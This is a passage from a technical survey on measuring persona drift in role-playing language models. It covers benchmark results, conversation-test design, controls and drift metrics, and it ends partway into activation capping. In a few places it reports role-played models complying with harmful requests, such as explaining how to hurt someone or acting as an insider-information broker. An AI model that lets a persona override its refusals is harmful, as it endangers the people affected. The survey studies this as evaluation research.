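| THEATRON, Wang, Jiang and colleagues | 102 decisions | Daily returns, with no early-late comparison | Same model without a persona | Market events | No |

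CharacterBench's histories vary in length, but sorting its scores by the number of earlier turns would not isolate drift. The items also differ in character and question, and other people or models wrote nearly all of the history. Zhou and colleagues ran some 20-turn chats to test preference training. At every turn, annotators saw replies from two models and continued the conversation with the better reply. This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it removes many slips from the history before they can affect later replies.

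RoleMRC's free chats run to several turns, but its 1,400 test items are mostly single-turn. GPT-4-turbo scores each reply 0 or 1 on qualities such as style and respect for the limits of the role's knowledge. In the two-turn items, it checks how the role responds when the user insists, and the conversation then ends. Lu, Li and colleagues use "drifting into narration" to describe a fault in a single reply.

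They also measure word overlap with reference answers. On one such measure, BLEU, a Llama model trained on RoleMRC scored 0.178 and the ordinary instruct version scored 0.023. The trained model had learned to write more like the references, but neither score helps predict whether it would still be in character by its thirtieth reply.

### Scores over 28 rounds

RMTBench is the exception among the role-play benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the user's messages to 80 role-played characters, and the tested model writes every reply. Each long dialogue combines four randomly chosen blocks. In a block, the user may ask about the character's life, ask which company developed the model, seek help that suits the character, state preferences the model should remember, or raise a sensitive topic that becomes more extreme over five messages.

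The published results give an average score out of 100 for each round. Scores for single rounds are noisy, so the table below shows the averages for the first five and the last five of the 28 rounds.

| Model | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.7 | 68.7 |
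| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8 | 63.1 |
| Mistral-Large | 75.0 | 65.3 |

The six open models' scores fell by 5 to 10 points, and the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, fell from 83.1 in the first round to 74.2 in the last. Claude's decline conflicts with Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that closed models sustain their performance while open models decline.

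The type of question affects these scores too. Seven of the ten models lost between 3 and 6 points from the fourth round to the fifth, and most regained much of that in the sixth. The fifth round may contain harder questions, because blocks on sensitive topics end with their fifth and most extreme message, and preference blocks end with memory questions on which every model scores below 50. Harder questions probably don't explain the whole decline over 28 rounds, though, since three models scored higher at the end with the same user messages.

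It is much less clear that the decline is persona drift. Each round's score combines emotional expression, plot, safety, memory for preferences and other qualities, so a model could lose points for duller plots while staying in character. The "character maintenance" score is more relevant, but its judge checks only whether a reply reveals that an AI is speaking, so Edda's tidy list for the journey upriver would probably pass.

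Two side experiments are more informative. In the first, Xiang and colleagues replaced the models' own earlier replies with ones by ChatGPT-4o. Five models' scores rose by about 4 points on average, with small models gaining the most. In English, Qwen2.5-7B's score for understanding the character rose from 60.2 to 73.8, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 86.0 to 88.0. The good replies in the history apparently served as examples to copy. A drift test should therefore use the model's own replies as the history, because another model's replies may hide drift. CharacterBench's preset histories may inflate weak models' scores for the same reason.

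In the second, they tested the blocks separately, each in a new conversation. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 in English, compared with 65.7 when the blocks were joined. This comparison keeps the type of question the same and changes what comes before it, so it is better evidence than the scores by round that long conversations hurt this model. ChatGPT-4o did slightly worse on separate blocks in English, 79.3 against 80.7, so not every model shows this effect.

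The same data could support a limited test of recovery. Some blocks try to break the character's role and others don't, so a researcher could compare the replies that follow each kind. A test of correction would need a different design, because Claude wrote the user's messages before the model had replied, so the user can't object to a slip that Claude didn't anticipate.

### Separating identity from mood

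None of the scores so far would distinguish Edda's grief after her brother drowns from a loss of character. Qi and colleagues try to do this by giving each character fixed traits and a changing psychological state. GPT-4o estimates how much each event changes the character's mood, by up to 2 points in either direction, and a program adds the change to a running total between 0 and 10. Two slower totals track the character's sense of purpose and its stress. An LLM judge then scores each reply as

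$$\text{PCC}_t=\min\left(L_t,\;\frac{S_t+M_t}{2}\right)$$

where $L_t$ is the reply's fit with the fixed traits, $S_t$ its fit with the current mood and $M_t$ its fit with purpose and stress. PCC stands for persona consistency critic, the name of the judge.

Because PCC is the minimum of the separate scores, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Suppose Edda, who distrusts strangers, sobs as she tells a passing merchant about the drowning. Her reply might score 1 for mood and purpose but 0 for traits, so its PCC is 0, where an average would give 0.5. If she instead haggles as if nothing has happened, she might score 1 for traits but 0.2 for mood and purpose, so her PCC is 0.2. A tester who sees the separate scores can tell the two failures apart.

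Qi and colleagues say that an introvert need not act introverted in every reply, but the trait score gives only 0.25 to a reply that neither shows nor contradicts a trait. That is much closer to the score for a contradiction (0) than for a clear display (1). Edda would lose most of her marks for saying "The river is high today." Tuning a model to this score would reward it for mentioning its traits constantly.

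Their experiment used five personas and three models, with events that begin well and turn bad. Each persona went through roughly 100 to 150 turns across five runs. Elsewhere they count 2,185 replies over 15 combinations of persona and model, or about 29 per run. Their system averaged 0.92 on PCC, and a simple persona prompt averaged 0.73. Almost all of the gap came from mood, where their system scored 0.98 and the simple prompt 0.57. The simple prompt already scored 0.95 on fixed traits.

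That comparison provides little evidence about drift. The model with the simple prompt was given only its profile and the current event, with no memory of its earlier replies, so every reply was effectively a first reply. Its prompt also gave a neutral mood throughout, which probably accounts for much of its low mood score. The definition of coherence requires trait scores that vary little from turn to turn, but the published results are averages.

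The system also rewrites replies that score below 0.6. It raised 55 of 61 severely inconsistent replies above that threshold, according to the same judge that had flagged them. Each rewrite repairs only one reply, and Qi and colleagues don't check whether the character stays consistent over the next five.

### A hundred decisions in a row

Wang, Jiang and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty of rating dialogue by looking only at actions. On each trading day, a model receives one share's price and news and chooses to buy, hold or sell. It plays an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor, except in an extra set of runs with no persona. The study runs each condition five times with each of four models.

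The distance between two runs is the share of days on which their actions differ. The persona ratio is the average distance between runs of different personas divided by the average distance between runs of the same persona. If two overconfident runs differ on 10% of days and an overconfident run differs from a herding run on 40%, the ratio for these runs is 4. A high ratio suggests that the persona is shaping the decisions.

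It can also come from a persona that has shrunk to a single habit. The overconfident Gemini-2.5-Flash bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, whatever the price did. It was perfectly stable, in the way that Edda would be if she answered every question with "Two coppers". The benchmark detects this with entropy,

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of days on which the model takes action $a$. Entropy is 0 if the model only ever buys and about 1.1 if it uses the three actions equally. At the other extreme, GPT-5.4-mini played an overconfident investor in Apple with varied actions, and its final returns ranged from −27% to +12% over five runs with the same instructions.

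With the plain persona prompt, every persona changed the models' actions compared with no persona, but not always as intended. Wang, Jiang and colleagues expected loss-averse investors to hold more often after a loss than after a gain. Compared with the runs without a persona, this tendency grew in only two of eight combinations of model and share, and neither increase was statistically significant. Comparison with runs without a persona can therefore show that the prompt still has an effect, but a tester also needs the profile to judge whether it is the right effect.

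THEATRON is long, but it is an easy test of persistence. Each day's prompt contains the full persona and a short summary of the last trade and the returns so far, instead of a growing conversation, so the persona description never gets farther back in the context, as Edda's does. The published analysis also compares whole runs with each other, but not early and late decisions within a run.

That comparison would be simple to add. The market changes from January to May, but in the same way for every run. A researcher could measure how much the herding investor differs from the model without a persona, both in the first 30 days and in the last 30. If the gap shrank, the persona would probably be fading, though the gap could also shrink because the market gave a herding investor less to react to.

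### The case for short benchmarks

Short benchmarks take little compute to run. CharacterBench's test set needs 3,250 replies from each model, and the same number would cover only 65 conversations of 50 turns. Short benchmarks are also well controlled, because every model answers the same question after the same history, so differences in score don't come from differences in the earlier conversation. This design is right for a developer who wants to know which models can play Edda from a one-page profile.

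Their rankings also carry over to longer conversations better than one might expect. CharacterBench's ranking agreed fairly well with people's ratings after long chats. In RMTBench's published scores, the order of the ten models in the first five rounds has a rank correlation of 0.85 with their order in the last five. The same judge scored both ends of the same dialogues, which may inflate that figure, but models that rank high early usually rank high at the end too.

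The ranking doesn't show how far each model falls, and the gaps between models grow. The best and worst of the ten were 11 points apart in the first five rounds and more than 19 apart in the last five. Doubao-1.5-Pro and Mistral-Large started within half a point of each other, so a five-round test would have given a developer no reason to prefer either, but Doubao was 11 points ahead by the last five rounds.

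## Building a conversation test that can show drift

A developer can learn little from published benchmarks about how the ferrywoman Edda will sound at turn 50, so finding out requires building a test. The six steps are to choose the personas, choose the kind of conversation, generate or collect it, choose the measurement points, ask the probe questions without altering the conversation, and add control conditions.

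Two large studies show how to build a conversation test that can show drift. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) tested characters assigned by a prompt. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the default assistant persona in long coding sessions.

### Choosing the personas

Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose eight well-known fictional characters from RoleBench because it is fairly clear how each should behave. They included the vain hunter Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the clueless office manager Michael Scott, the vampire Lestat and the murderous computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the character and told the model to stay in role and not reveal that it was an AI, even if asked.

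Some of these choices make drift harder to recognise. The descriptions summarise whole stories, so Lestat's prompt describes him growing from a selfish vampire into a more compassionate one. If he softens over 100 rounds, a judge can't tell from the profile whether that is drift. Describing a character at one point in the story would be safer. The judge also lowers a character's score for mentioning that it is a language model, which is awkward for HAL because he is a computer.

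A character's fame may also affect drift. The model would probably drift faster from an invented character such as Edda, who is described only in the prompt, than it did from these eight.

### Choosing the kind of conversation

Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared two kinds of conversation, interviews and task dialogues, each with 102 user messages. For the interviews, GPT-4o wrote questions that anyone could answer, such as where the character grew up or what their favourite book is. For the task dialogues, the researchers used messages from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. These messages include requests for a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon and a recipe for shortbread.

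The task dialogues resemble the series of practical questions that caused Edda to drift. A developer should test the kind of conversation that users will have, and preferably both kinds, since a character may drift much less in one than in the other.

Testers also need to check each message. The PRISM list includes "Who made you?", "What can you do?" and "What data can you access?", which people wrote to an AI system. These questions invite an out-of-character answer at any point in a conversation, so they may account for some of the character loss in the task dialogues. Testers could remove them or report the scores for them separately.

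### Scripted, simulated or real users

A tester can write the user's messages in advance, have another model play the user, or recruit people.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues scripted the user's messages. Every model received the same ones, so differences between models could not come from the user. The model under test wrote all the replies, so its own mistakes stayed in the conversation history. They also ran each dialogue in two orders to reduce the effect of where a question fell. Eight characters and one condition without a persona, each tested in two kinds of conversation and two orders, made 36 long dialogues per model.

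But a scripted user can't react when Edda slips out of character. A real user might complain, or might start treating Edda as an assistant and so speed up the drift.

A simulated user can react, but its habits may influence the character. Ko and Geiping measured this kind of influence by having seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models. They then compared the final replies using a measure of text similarity.

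When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies tended to resemble one another whatever the topic. When it debated a different model, its replies usually moved towards that model's style. Across 17 pairs, the distance between the two models' final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each debated itself. It was 68% smaller for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

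Some models also moved further towards their partners than others. On a scale where 0 is the model's usual end point and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved to 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano to 0.67. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more often. The models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to either end point, so the result wasn't a simple blend of two styles.

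These debates all had the same number of turns, so length can't explain why a model's final position varied with its partner. In an ordinary chat between two models, each turn both lengthens the conversation and adds another message in the partner's style. If Edda grows chatty by turn 30 with a chatty simulated traveller, a tester can't tell whether the length or the traveller caused it. The partner's influence may explain part of the change in Li and colleagues' early test, in which the agent began to follow its partner's prompt.

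Pairing a model with a copy of itself doesn't solve the problem, because each copy reads its own habits in the other's messages. A better check is to run the test with two or three different user models. If Edda drifts at the same rate with all of them, conversation length is the more likely cause. Ko and Geiping studied debating positions rather than characters, so the size of the effect may differ in role-play.

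Conversations with real users don't need an artificial partner, but long ones are scarce. A dialogue of 100 rounds is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Ding and colleagues found long conversations in software work, collecting 57 sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for their own projects. These people agreed in writing to share the sessions, which have between 28 and 2,484 user messages each.

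A real session happens only once, with one model, so Ding and colleagues compared 23 models by giving them all the same session, which a Claude model had produced. Most of the models therefore received another model's replies presented as their own. The comparison doesn't show how those models would have behaved after their own replies.

A script is probably best for Edda's main test, followed by a smaller number of conversations with people. Neither research team compared scripted users with real ones, so it is unclear how closely the results would match.

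### Choosing the measurement points

For a dialogue of $t$ rounds and $n$ measurement points, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut the conversation after round

$$k_i=\left\lfloor\frac{i\cdot t}{n-1}\right\rfloor,\qquad i=0,1,\dots,n-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 102 rounds and ten points, the cuts come after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102. Round 0 has no history, so it is the same as an ordinary single-question benchmark and serves as the starting value.

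Equal spacing can miss a fast change, because nothing is measured between rounds 0 and 11. Ding and colleagues measured the start of one session at steps 1, 5, 25, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 1,500, where a step is one message from the user or the agent. Two of the four models they tested changed noticeably between steps 1 and 25. For a 50-turn test of Edda, measuring at turns 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 50 would show both a sudden change and a slow one.

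### Asking probes without altering the conversation

If a tester interrupts at turn 10 to ask Edda whether she trusts strangers, her answer becomes part of the conversation history and reinforces the persona, which could delay the drift the test is meant to find. Asking whether she is an AI could instead make the drift happen sooner.

The solution is to copy the conversation up to the chosen point, ask the question in the copy, record the answer and throw the copy away. The original continues as if nobody had asked. Luz de Araujo and colleagues call their version dialogue conditioning. They place the first $k$ rounds of a finished dialogue, $h_k$, before every item $x$ in a standard test set $D$, and average the scores:

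$$M(f_\theta,p,h_k,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f_\theta(p,h_k,x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $p$ the persona prompt and $s$ the scoring rule. Only the history changes between measurement points.

The method also saves much computing. XSTest, one of the test sets, has 450 questions, so ten histories require 4,500 answers. Holding a new conversation for every question at every length would require about 228,000 further replies for just one character and one kind of dialogue.

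Besides XSTest, which measures refusals, the researchers used 44 interview questions about personality, 129 to 272 questions about each character's life and expertise, 310 general instructions, and the 294 items of IFBench. IFBench sets rules that a program can check, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions.

Ding and colleagues copy a coding session in the same way and use 25 short probes. Four are about identity ("Who are you?"), eight about experience ("What did you do yesterday?"), four about preferences ("What's your favorite book?"), four about the relationship with the user ("Are we friends?"), and five about the model as a programmer, including one on its favourite programming language. The main results use only these last five.

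Before each probe, the researchers tell the model to set the coding task aside for one unrelated question. That instruction could prompt a more personal answer, so they removed it in a check on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The real session and the control differed by about 1.2 points without the instruction and 1.1 with it, on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Adding control conditions

The most useful control for a character is the same model with no persona, answering the same user messages. It reveals reversion and also shows whether the model gets worse in long conversations even without a persona. In the task dialogues, answers to general instructions got worse in the later rounds with and without a persona, so the persona can't have been the only cause.

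A different control separates the content of a conversation from its length. Ding and colleagues replaced the real session with meaningless text of the same length, divided into the same pattern of turns. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which history came before it. For model $\mathcal{M}$ at step $t$, the drift gap over the set of probes $P$ is

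$$\Delta(t,\mathcal{M})=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p}-\bar J^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right]$$

where $\bar J$ is the average score for a probe. Suppose a model says after the filler that it has no favourite language, which scores 3, and says after the real session that it prefers Python, which scores 0. If its other four answers don't change, the gap is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6.

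The choice of control can matter as much as the choice of model. In a comparison across sessions, the average gap was 0.20 when the control was meaningless text and 0.68 when it was an empty history. Much of the change from a fresh chat therefore seems to come from having any long text in the context. A tester whose only control was a fresh chat would attribute the whole change to the coding session.

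Ding and colleagues also asked plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, whose answers shouldn't change with the persona. The gap was zero for 21 of 22 models.

Each condition needs enough answers, because a small sample can show a large effect in the wrong direction. With five answers per condition at one late point in the session, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00, meaning it sounded more like an assistant after the real session. With 125 answers per condition, the gap was +0.44. Missing answers from the company hosting the model had made the small sample worse.

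### Eight characters over 102 rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller judge model, Atla Selene Mini, scored everything except IFBench. One of the researchers rated 250 items by hand to check the judge's scores.

| Measure | Interviews | Task dialogues | Judge's agreement with the human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
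| Ratings of each reply for knowledge, style and staying in role | Fell, significantly only in the last rounds | Fell significantly from round 7 | 64% identical, 94% within one point |
| Big Five personality | Moved away from the character and towards the model without a persona | Same, and ended closer to the model without a persona | 62% identical, 88% within one point |
| Questions about the character's life and expertise | Fell | Fell | 72% identical |
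| General instructions | Rose to the level without a persona | Rose, then fell | 58% identical |
| IFBench | No clear trend | Declined, mostly not significantly | Scored by a program |
| Refusing unsafe requests | Rose | Rose, but less | 98% identical |
| Refusing safe requests | Rose | Fell | 98% identical |

As the dialogues went on, the models became less faithful to their personas on every measure. Every dialogue fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to the persona description at the end. The decline was smaller in larger models, but still significant in the largest ones.

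In the interviews, ratings of ordinary replies hardly fell until the last rounds, but answers to the fixed questions about the character's life and expertise were significantly worse at every measurement point after the start. Perhaps an interview makes it easy to sound like the character, because every question is about them. A tester who rated only the ordinary replies could have missed much of the decline.

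The characters came to sound like the ordinary assistant. The researchers showed this with a program that finds words typical of one set of texts but not another. At the start, "Magnificent" was typical of Gaston's answers, while phrases such as "As an AI" were typical of the model without a persona. As the dialogues went on, the character's words became rarer and the assistant's more common. By the last round, the program found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the character from the assistant. This is good evidence of reversion that doesn't depend on a judge model.

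Reversion made the models better at following general instructions. At the start of an interview, a model playing a character followed them less well than the same model without a character. It caught up over the interview, but only because it was losing the character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that playing a character trades off against following instructions. If so, a developer who sees Edda's answers getting more useful over a conversation should check whether she still sounds like Edda.

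The safety results follow a similar pattern. At first, the characters complied with more harmful requests than the model without a persona, and refused more harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially answered a question about how to hurt someone, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview. The same model, playing the witch Mary Sibley, initially helped a user stage a massacre for a television show, but later refused. So a character's safety on the first turn doesn't show how it will behave later, and a method that prevents drift might also preserve the early willingness to help with harmful requests.

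The judge's overall agreement with the human rater was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa was 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character and only 0.12 for general instructions. The researchers attribute the lowest figure to answers that were often equally good or equally bad, so the judge and the rater picked between them more or less arbitrarily. IFBench, which needs no judge, therefore provides stronger evidence for the trade-off. There too, the characters scored below the model without a persona in most rounds.

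### The default assistant in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues measured movement away from the default assistant persona, so their scale would give misleading results for a character. If Edda turned completely into an assistant, she would score a perfect 3. A tester can borrow the copying method and the controls, but needs probes and a rubric written for Edda.

Twenty-three models were tested on one session of 9,643 steps, all but one of them at 12 points. Seventeen models had an average gap of at least 0.30. The table gives six examples.

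| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.1 both have gaps close to zero, but for different reasons. Llama sounded like an assistant after both histories. Opus already expressed personal preferences after meaningless text, so its score had little room to fall. Reports of a drift gap should therefore include both scores used to calculate it.

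Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near zero at step 5 but had reached 0.68 by step 25. When the researchers then ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement point and shrank slightly afterwards. Because the effect appears early and then stays roughly level, it looks more like a response to the kind of text in the context than gradual drift.

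The main tests gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole session, so it read roughly the same amount of text at late points as at early ones. That makes a slow build-up harder to detect. With the full history, the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end, but the uncertainty ranged from −0.17 to +0.18, so the result is compatible with a gradual change as large as Sonnet 5's average gap.

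Scores stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced a session with a shuffled version or with someone else's unrelated session. Real coding work of any kind seems to make the models more personal, though Claude Code sessions had about twice the effect of Codex CLI sessions on the same model. Edda's tester should run the same check by placing a different character's task dialogue before her probes. If her persona fades just as much, the cause is the kind of conversation rather than anything that happened in hers.

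The average size of the effect depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Sonnet 5's gap across the 57 sessions at +0.17, while a GPT judge scored it at −0.12, which would mean that real sessions made the model more like an assistant. The combined score from five judges was +0.04, about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models changed most, and all of them ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

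Some of the evidence, such as reply length, doesn't depend on a judge. The researchers asked four Claude models for a single command with no introduction, in three different sessions. The typical reply was between 1.5 and 10 times as long after the real session as after the filler. Newer models also differ widely on the judged probes. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, the largest of any model, while GPT-6 Astra had almost none, at +0.01.

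## Turning repeated measurements into a drift score

After a test, the developer has a series of ratings, such as scores for the ferrywoman Edda's temper at turns 0, 10, 20 and 50. To turn these into a drift score, the developer has to decide what to compare the later ratings with and how to summarise the difference.

### Choosing a reference condition

Suppose a judge rates short temper from 0 to 10. Edda's profile corresponds to a 9, and a model playing no character scores 2. Three models play Edda for 50 turns.

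| Model | First answers | Turn 50 | Change from first answers | Distance from profile at turn 50 | Distance from the model without a persona at turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | −4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 9 | +3 | 0 | 7 |

Model B starts out of character and stays there, so it shows no drift when measured against its own first answers. Yet it ends up further from Edda's profile than model A, which drifted the most. Model C moves almost as far as model A, but towards the profile, so a score that ignores direction would wrongly count its improvement as drift.

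A model's first answers are the best reference for detecting change, because a judge who is always too harsh will be too harsh on both the first and last answers. But the first answers don't show whether the model played the character correctly to begin with. The tester can check that against the character's profile, but somebody has to decide that "short-tempered" means a score of 9 and not 7. Comparing the character with the same model without a persona shows whether the character is reverting to the model's default behavior, but that default can change during the conversation too. If the default temper score rises from 2 to 4 over 50 turns, the tester should compare Edda's last answers with the 4.

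### Change in rated fidelity

The simplest drift score is the average change in rating per turn. If $F_i$ is the fidelity rating at turn $t_i$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar F$ are the averages, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(F_i-\bar F)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

Suppose Edda scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 out of 5 at turns 0, 10, 20 and 50. The slope is −50/1,400, or about −0.036 points a turn.

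A slope describes a steady decline well and a sudden one badly. Another model scores 5, 3, 3 and 3 at the same turns. It leaves character sooner and stays out longer, but its slope is only −0.029. The area under the drift curve ranks the two models correctly. With $D_i$ as the drift at turn $t_i$, here the number of points lost since turn 0, the area is

$$A=\sum_i (t_{i+1}-t_i)\,\frac{D_i+D_{i+1}}{2}$$

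The areas are 60 for the first model and 90 for the second. Dividing each area by the 50 turns gives average losses of 1.2 and 1.8 points, which testers can compare across conversations of different lengths. An area does not show when the model slipped or whether it came back, so the tester should publish the curve too. The consistency metrics that Abdulhai and colleagues used as rewards have the same limitation.

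### Distance between early and late answers

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) measures drift without a judge. It simulates conversations between a responder and a client with an assigned persona. Before the conversation and at several points during it, the client is asked what values guide its decisions "in this situation", how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. These questions are asked in separate calls, so the answers never enter the conversation.

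An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. If $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $A_t$ the answer at turn $t$ and $E$ the embedding, drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1-\frac{E(A_0)\cdot E(A_t)}{\lVert E(A_0)\rVert\,\lVert E(A_t)\rVert}$$

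The score is 0 for vectors with the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors with opposite directions. Luo and Laban summarise each conversation by the area under the curve of these scores.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose Edda first answers the question about stress with "I tie up the boat and wait", which has the embedding (4, 3). At turn 20 she replies, "I moor and sit it out", which has the embedding (3, 4). The dot product of the vectors is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, and each vector has length 5. The cosine is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, and the drift is 0.04. Her meaning hasn't changed, so all the drift comes from the paraphrase.

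Luo and Laban justify their score by assuming that embeddings hardly change under paraphrase, and the differences they report are small enough for this assumption to matter. They compared an ordinary conversation history with one that labels every earlier message "self" or "partner" from the speaker's own point of view. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the labels reduced drift on the stress question by 0.042, the largest reduction in any of their comparisons. Paraphrasing should inflate the drift scores in both conditions about equally, so the comparison may well be sound, but a drift of 0.04 in a single conversation means very little.

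Human raters saw a much clearer difference. They found echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role, in 82% of a sample of GPT-4o-mini conversations with the ordinary history and in none with the new labels. The probes ask only about the client's values and motives, which it can apparently still describe much as before even after it has started giving advice.

The score also rises when a character changes for good reason. A client who has just received useful advice about stress should answer the stress question differently. If Edda's brother drowns, a tester can write a second reference answer for her and compare her later replies with it.

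Measures of wording can mistake harmless paraphrase for drift, as *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) warns. The paper runs the same prompt repeatedly to see how much the answers vary anyway. Edda's tester could do the same by asking each probe 20 times before the conversation starts. If those answers typically lie 0.05 apart, a distance of 0.06 at turn 30 is not evidence of drift.

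### Testing the drift score with controls

Before trusting a drift score, a tester should check that it stays low when nothing important has changed and rises when something has. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a different kind of drift. The paper examines whether facts stored about a user, such as age or disability, change a model's reasoning on questions where those facts should be irrelevant.

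A labelling model assigns each reasoning step to one of 11 categories of values, and the score compares the sequence of categories with the sequence for the same question without any stored facts. If the steps are practical, protective and personal without the facts, and practical, personal and personal with them, one step in three differs and the score is 0.33. Paraphrase is less of a problem with this method because a reworded step usually stays in the same category. The labels are noisy, though. When a model labelled the same responses twice, the two sets of labels matched a little over 80% of the time.

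Fang and colleagues used filler words, blank space and punctuation as a negative control, which should not change the score. Their positive control was a major life event, such as a bereavement or job loss, which should raise it. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the meaningless additions raised the score by 11.3% over its ordinary level, and life events raised it by 77.8%. In the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the increases were 2.0% and 23.2%. Only the increases for life events were statistically significant.

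Sonnet's response to stray punctuation and filler was about half as large as Qwen's response to a life event, so raw percentages are a poor way to compare models. Fang and colleagues therefore express each effect relative to the noise in the same model:

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\mu_{\text{treatment}}-\mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is an average score and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the score under the meaningless additions. For example, Edda's drift score might average 0.05 after such additions, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If it averages 0.11 after 50 turns of conversation, $d_{\text{rel}}$ is 3.

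Edda's tester could use blank lines or reworded probes as the negative control, and could delete her profile or replace it with a kindly innkeeper's as the positive control. A score that hardly moves when the whole profile is missing won't detect a profile that is gradually losing its influence. In DriftLens, bereavement is supposed to raise the score, but here a jump after Edda's brother drowns would show that the score counts character development as drift.

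### The Assistant Axis

A tester who can run the model directly can also look for drift in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. The best-known such measure is the Assistant Axis. To find it, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including jesters, ghosts and consultants, with five system prompts for each. Every model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model rated how fully each response took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses. They also averaged the activations from the model acting as its ordinary self.

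If $a_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the default assistant and $a_r$ the average for role $r$, counting only responses that fully played the role, the axis is

$$v=a_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_r$$

where $R$ is the number of roles with enough usable responses. To measure a later reply, the researchers average its activations and project them onto $v$, which gives a single number for how far along the axis they lie. High values are typical of the assistant and low values of other characters.

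Lu and colleagues found drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, where this projection fell. The fall appeared in averages across 100 conversations per topic, regardless of which of three models played the user.

The falling curves are weaker evidence of gradual drift than they appear. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The curves may therefore fall partly because the users' messages became more emotional or more probing. A tester could separate gradual drift from the effect of these messages by giving the model the same neutral probe at several points and projecting its answers onto the axis.

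These conversations concern the default assistant persona. For an assigned character, reversion should show up as a rise in the projection. In one conversation, for example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information, and its projection dropped far below the assistant's range. The user then asked for explanations and how-to advice, and the projection climbed back. At that point the model refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had complied with earlier ones every time. Practical questions had the same effect on Edda.

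Testers should take the reading only from the model's own replies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) measured one conversation twice, once normally and once while holding the model near the assistant end of the axis. The two readings differed during the model's replies but were nearly identical during the user's messages. Averaging over the whole transcript would therefore make any drift look smaller.

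The axis may also need recomputing for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the assistant's direction in other languages with the English axis. The cosine similarity was 0.725 for one group of languages, apparently those with plenty of training text, and 0.604 for the group with the least. If Edda spoke a language from the second group, a tester using the English axis might record a change in language as a change in persona.

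### Limiting activations along the axis

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift, with a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers of the network, they replace the activation $h$ with

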